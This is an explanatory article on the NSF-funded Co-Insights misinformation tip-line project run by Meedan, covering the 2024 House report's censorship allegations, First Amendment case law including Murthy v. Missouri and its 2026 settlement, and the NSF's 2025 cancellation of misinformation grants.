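The Michigan plan was stricter than Co-Insights about what counts as misinformation. Resnick and Berinsky required every topic in their database to be "homogeneous", with all its posts similarly misleading and similarly harmful. Workers were to search for counterexamples and narrow the topic if they found any. "Undermining trust in mainstream media" would fail that test. On subjects that divide Americans by party, juries were to include both Republicans and Democrats, and people could appeal a judgement by submitting new evidence. Meedan's announcement and the project's abstract describe no comparable procedure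 for choosing narratives. Mistakes about a narrative would have had milder consequences, because they would have led to an explainer rather than a penalty, but a project that labels political opinions still needs some check of this kind.

### Is it like a spam filter?

Meedan says Co-Insights helped people to "understand and evaluate the information they see online". It stresses that using the tools is voluntary, and presents the work on narratives, alongside educational materials and dialogue between cultures, as a way to go beyond checking one claim at a time. It writes that all this can lead "away from content moderation" and towards something more like a spam filter or an antivirus program on a person's own computer.

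The comparison to spam filters and antivirus programs is right that control is at the receiving end. Like them, a tip line leaves other people's copies alone, whereas a platform that deletes a post deletes it for everyone.

In other respects a spam filter is a poor match for a tip line. Email providers generally turn spam filters on by default, and the filters scan every incoming message and move some to a folder the recipient may never open. A tip line examines only what a user sends it and hides nothing. Antivirus software is closer on consent, since people often install it themselves, but it also scans automatically and may block what it finds. Meedan's analogy therefore makes the tip lines sound more restrictive than they were. It would better suit the on-phone filter that some of the project's researchers had suggested before the NSF contract.

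What the software has to recognise also differs. Spam filters can rely heavily on signs such as a forged sender or thousands of identical copies, and most recipients agree that they don't want spam. But recipients disagree about whether a newspaper neglected a type of crime.

Meedan gives no date for this wording, but it may well be older than the February 2024 report, and there is no good reason to read it as a reply. According to the current page, the project ended in 2024, so someone revised the page then or later, but a shorter version by Meedan describes the work in the present tense. The Blaze quotes the spam comparison from Meedan's website, along with a phrase about "supporting free speech" that the current page lacks. The Blaze's article does not mention the report, and it refers to Twitter as X, a name the company adopted in July 2023.

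Meedan does not appear to have publicly answered the report. According to The Blaze, neither Meedan nor the NSF responded when the Daily Caller News Foundation asked for comment on the award. Some simple questions are therefore still open, such as what the 750,000 articles were and whether the narratives on the slides remained in use.

### Did the NSF hide the project?

House staff also accused the NSF of trying to cover up its actions, a charge that appears in the report's title. They wrote that officials removed videos and hid public information about funding after requests from outlets the officials disliked, and that the agency required teams to send it press releases before publication. On 2 February 2023 Pozmantier warned participating universities about groups that wanted to show the projects "in a negative light". He wrote that the NSF was not responding to people interested in attacking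 its programmes, and added, "It's best if you also ignore it." The NSF shunned outlets including the Daily Caller and Just the News.

An NSF spokesman told The Epoch Times that the agency had never tried to hide its investments in Track F, and that it did not follow the media policy set out in the documents. Pozmantier's email is hard to reconcile with the second claim. An agency that spends public money should expect hostile questions about it, but the programme's director was advising the people he funded not to answer them.

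The charge of concealment is weak against Meedan, though. The NSF issued no press release about the second phase, but Meedan announced its $5 million award in October 2022, almost four months before Pozmantier's email. Meedan named the NSF as the funder, listed the partners, and disclosed the crawling, the controversy detection and the sorting of claims into narratives, all of which later drew criticism. The NSF's public award sheet from the same month lists the contract number, Hale and the five co-principal investigators, and Pozmantier's email address.

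The slides included details the public did not have. The 2022 announcement disclosed that Meedan would crawl content and classify misleading narratives, but not that it had claimed to monitor 750,000 articles a day or that one of its examples was a complaint about the New York Times.

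## Was a First Amendment violation shown, and what followed the report?

House staff argued in the February 2024 report that the NSF violated the First Amendment by funding Co-Insights and the other tools, but they did not show this for Co-Insights. A violation would require an official to have coerced or controlled somebody's decision to restrict speech, and House staff documented only funding. The closest thing to a court test of their theory, a lawsuit against a different agency, ended in a settlement. In 2025, under a new administration, the NSF nevertheless stopped supporting much of this kind of research, but Co-Insights had already ended.

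### What would count as a violation?

The government may take sides when it speaks for itself and may try to persuade others, but it may not threaten people over their views or use its power to make one private party suppress another's speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) traces this distinction to the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to check whether the distributors had complied. Although the notices were worded as requests for cooperation, the Court held that this was a system of informal censorship.

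In May 2024 the Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo*. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had told an insurer she might overlook unrelated infractions if it stopped serving gun groups. The justices held unanimously that the NRA had a plausible case and that an inducement could be as coercive as a threat.

The point about inducements helps House staff most, since $5.75 million is an inducement. But the regulator allegedly wanted the insurer to cut off the NRA, whereas the NSF paid Meedan to build tools that answer people's questions and help fact-checkers find claims, which does not require anyone to cut off a speaker.

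A First Amendment claim could also treat Meedan's own actions as the government's, but public funding alone does not normally make them so. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn (1982)* describes a private school that fired six teachers and counsellors for criticising its policies. The state paid the tuition of students it had sent there, yet the Supreme Court ruled that the school had not acted on the state's behalf. *Blum v. Yaretsky*, an encyclopedia entry on that ruling and a companion case, gives the general rule that the government is normally responsible for private conduct only if it coerced or significantly encouraged that conduct.

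Suppose someone forwards a blogger's post to a tip line and gets a fact-check that the blogger considers wrong. To hold the NSF responsible, the blogger would have to show that its officials dictated or significantly encouraged the verdict. The exhibits on Meedan are materials that Meedan sent to the NSF, not instructions from the NSF. The NSF did keep some control through its regular meetings and the second-year review, but checking that a team delivers its software is different from telling a fact-checker which rumours are false.

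The blogger would also have to show that the verdict restricted the post, but a post stays up after a tip line fact-checks it. Even if NSF officials had written the fact-check themselves, it would have been government speech, which is allowed to favour a viewpoint.

That rule also makes it hard to base a constitutional claim on the best criticism of Co-Insights, which concerns its choice of misinformation narratives. In *Vullo* the justices described the ballot box as the main check on viewpoint discrimination in the government's own speech. A voter can reasonably object to a federal agency paying for a project that treats distrust of the mainstream media as a problem, even if no court finds that the agency broke the law.

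WiseDex came closer to a First Amendment violation, but a platform that used it would still have made its own decision unless an official pressed it to act. The Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024) confirms that the project failed to get second-phase funding.

### What the courts decided, and what they left open

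The main case on government pressure and social media is the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies, saying they had pushed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. Judge Terry Doughty of the federal district court in western Louisiana issued a broad order against the officials, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version. In February 2024, the month of the House report, Jordan and 44 other members of Congress filed a brief in the case.

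On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the order by six votes to three. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Because the plaintiffs wanted to stop future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to one of the officials.

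The plaintiffs could not show this. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content, and had begun to suppress the plaintiffs' Covid posts before the communications at issue started. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the best evidence, and the Court accepted that she might be able to link some past restrictions to officials. But the officials' most intense contacts with the platforms had largely subsided by the time she sued in 2022.

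The Court therefore never decided whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, so neither side can cite the ruling as an answer. The ruling does show how hard a lawsuit over Co-Insights would be. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had to connect officials to platforms, while someone suing over Co-Insights would have to connect the NSF to Meedan, Meedan to a platform, and the platform to a particular post. A writer who held back for fear of the project's crawler would face another obstacle, because the Court also held that people cannot create standing by censoring themselves over a harm that is not "certainly impending".

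The case then went back to Doughty, who allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence of standing. Before they got far, the Trump administration, which agreed with the lawsuit's central accusation, took over the defence. Both sides signed a settlement on 23 March 2026. Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) reports that Doughty accepted it on 25 March, which ended the case.

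The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening five platforms with punishment to get them to suppress the plaintiffs' posts. The restriction lasts ten years. It does not cover anyone else's posts or bind the NSF. The three agencies may still tell a platform that a post is false.

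Officials have described the settlement as more than this. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* says the decree bars "the federal government" from using coercion to censor "the American people". In the Justice Department's (2026) announcement of the settlement, Attorney General Pamela Bondi said the Biden administration had "coerced social media companies to stifle free speech". The parties agreed in the decree that it "shall not be construed as evidence or as an admission" on any issue of law or fact, except where the text explicitly says otherwise.

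One passage in the decree does bear on projects like Co-Insights. The parties agreed that speech does not lose its constitutional protection because officials, academics or anyone else label it "misinformation". That is right, and the principle would cover the complaint about the New York Times on Meedan's slide, but it does not stop anyone from applying the label.

A second lawsuit, *The Daily Wire v. State Department*, was much closer to the House staff's theory because it concerned funding. A State Department office had supported two organisations' work against foreign disinformation, and both organisations separately rated American news outlets as unreliable. The outlets argued that the support made the government responsible for those ratings, even if it had not paid for them directly (DiResta, 2026, *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*).

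The plaintiffs' theory was plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but the court never ruled on its merits. When the government settled in April 2026, it agreed that until 2036 the State Department would not fund or promote tools intended to suppress, downgrade or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. A similar promise from the NSF would probably rule out another project like Co-Insights, but the State Department's promise does not establish what the Constitution requires. DiResta is not a neutral observer, since she formerly worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that faced similar accusations. However, the wording of the *Murthy* decree supports her point that it settled no facts.

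Private researchers have also faced lawsuits directly. Masnick (2026) reports in *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* that Doughty dismissed a case that Hines and Jim Hoft, another *Murthy* plaintiff, had brought against academics and their institutions. Masnick is scathing about the suit, but he quotes the ruling at length. The researchers had logged 19 items involving Hoft's website or its social media accounts, and in some cases had recommended that platforms remove his posts. Doughty still found that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The exhibits on Meedan contain no such recommendation to a platform, so a similar suit against Meedan would have weaker facts to support it.

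### The dispute in Congress

The NSF had defended its programme in a letter of June 2023, eight months before the House report came out. It wrote that the funded projects had gone through merit review, in which experts judge proposals, and that Congress had directed it to support research in this area. It also pointed out that it had chosen Track F's topic in 2020, under the first Trump administration.

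The date is good evidence against the idea that the Biden administration invented the programme to silence its opponents. It is less informative about the individual awards, which the NSF made in September 2021, after Biden took office. Neither merit review nor a direction from Congress would excuse a constitutional violation, if one had occurred.

On 6 February 2024, House Republicans released the report, held a morning hearing on it, and subpoenaed the NSF. Jordan wrote to the agency's director that Congress needed to find out how far NSF officials had "coerced, pressured, worked with, or relied upon" companies and third parties to censor speech. He complained that the NSF had not produced any records of its communications with the organisations it funded, although the committee had obtained some from other sources. Those records were the evidence most needed to support the legal claim,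 and the committee was still asking for them when it published its accusation. An NSF spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the agency "does not engage in censorship and has no role in content policies or regulations".

The House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024) lists four witnesses:

- Katelynn Richardson, a reporter at the Daily Caller News Foundation who had written critically about the NSF programme
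- Lee Fang, an investigative journalist
- Greg Lukianoff, head of the free-speech group FIRE
- Norman Eisen of the Brookings Institution

Jordan said in his opening statement that the government was turning AI into a weapon "to limit speech in real time and at scale". He quoted the WiseDex pitch but did not name Meedan. Stacey Plaskett, the panel's senior Democrat, complained that this was the sixth hearing on the same subject and then talked mostly about what Donald Trump might do with a second term. Republican Thomas Massie submitted the text of a bill to ban federal spending on disinformation research grants.

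The Science Committee's Democrats replied the next day in a statement from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. They noted that their committee, not Jordan's, had jurisdiction over the NSF. They said that the researchers under attack, including undergraduate and graduate students, had received death threats, and they urged the NSF to keep funding the work. They called the report "baseless" but did not discuss any of its exhibits, such as those covering the 750,000 articles a day or the list of narratives.

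### What changed in 2025

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed an executive order titled "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". He wrote that the previous administration had infringed Americans' speech rights "under the guise of combatting" misinformation, and told the attorney general to investigate the past four years and recommend remedies. The passages the Justice Department quotes are about pressure on social media companies, not research grants.

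The NSF extended the policy to research in April 2025. It announced that it would no longer support work aimed at combating misinformation if that work could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech, and it cancelled existing grants. Parts of the announcement closely followed the wording of Trump's order, which suggests that the order was the immediate cause. The agency also cut grants on diversity and inclusion at the time, so misinformation research was only one of the new administration's targets.

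The House report was one of several influences on this policy, and it is impossible to say how much it contributed. The *Murthy* plaintiffs had been making similar accusations since 2022, and conservative outlets had criticised the NSF's grants in 2023. DiResta notes that in late 2024 Congress had already defunded the State Department office at the centre of the *Daily Wire* case.

The New York Times reviewed abstracts of the cancelled grants and found that none called for censoring content. This is evidence against the idea that the NSF was openly funding censorship, but an abstract is only a short public summary. The most awkward material on Meedan came from its pitch slides and a private email, which a review of abstracts would have missed.

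If Democrats won a majority in the House, they would decide what the Judiciary and Science committees investigate and could press the NSF to fund misinformation research again. But the House alone could not revoke an executive order, and researchers whose projects closed in 2025 may have moved on to other work.

### What became of Co-Insights?

Meedan says the project concluded in 2024 and does not mention a cancellation. The timing fits an ordinary ending, because Meedan announced the award for the 24-month second phase in October 2022, so the work would have been due to finish around autumn 2024. That was before Trump returned to office and about half a year before the NSF cancelled grants. The cancellations probably did not affect Co-Insights, although they made an NSF-funded successor unlikely.

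Check, the software underlying Co-Insights, is still in use. Hale and colleagues reported in 2024 that more than 230,000 people used it each year. Meedan counts 143,631 unique users in 2025, which is at least 37% fewer, but it does not explain how it counted, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Tip lines also tend to be busiest around elections, which could explain some of the difference.

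The 58 tip lines that Check powered in 2025 averaged about 2,500 users each over the year, or roughly seven new people a day. These figures are worldwide, and Meedan does not say how many people used the AAPI groups' tip lines.
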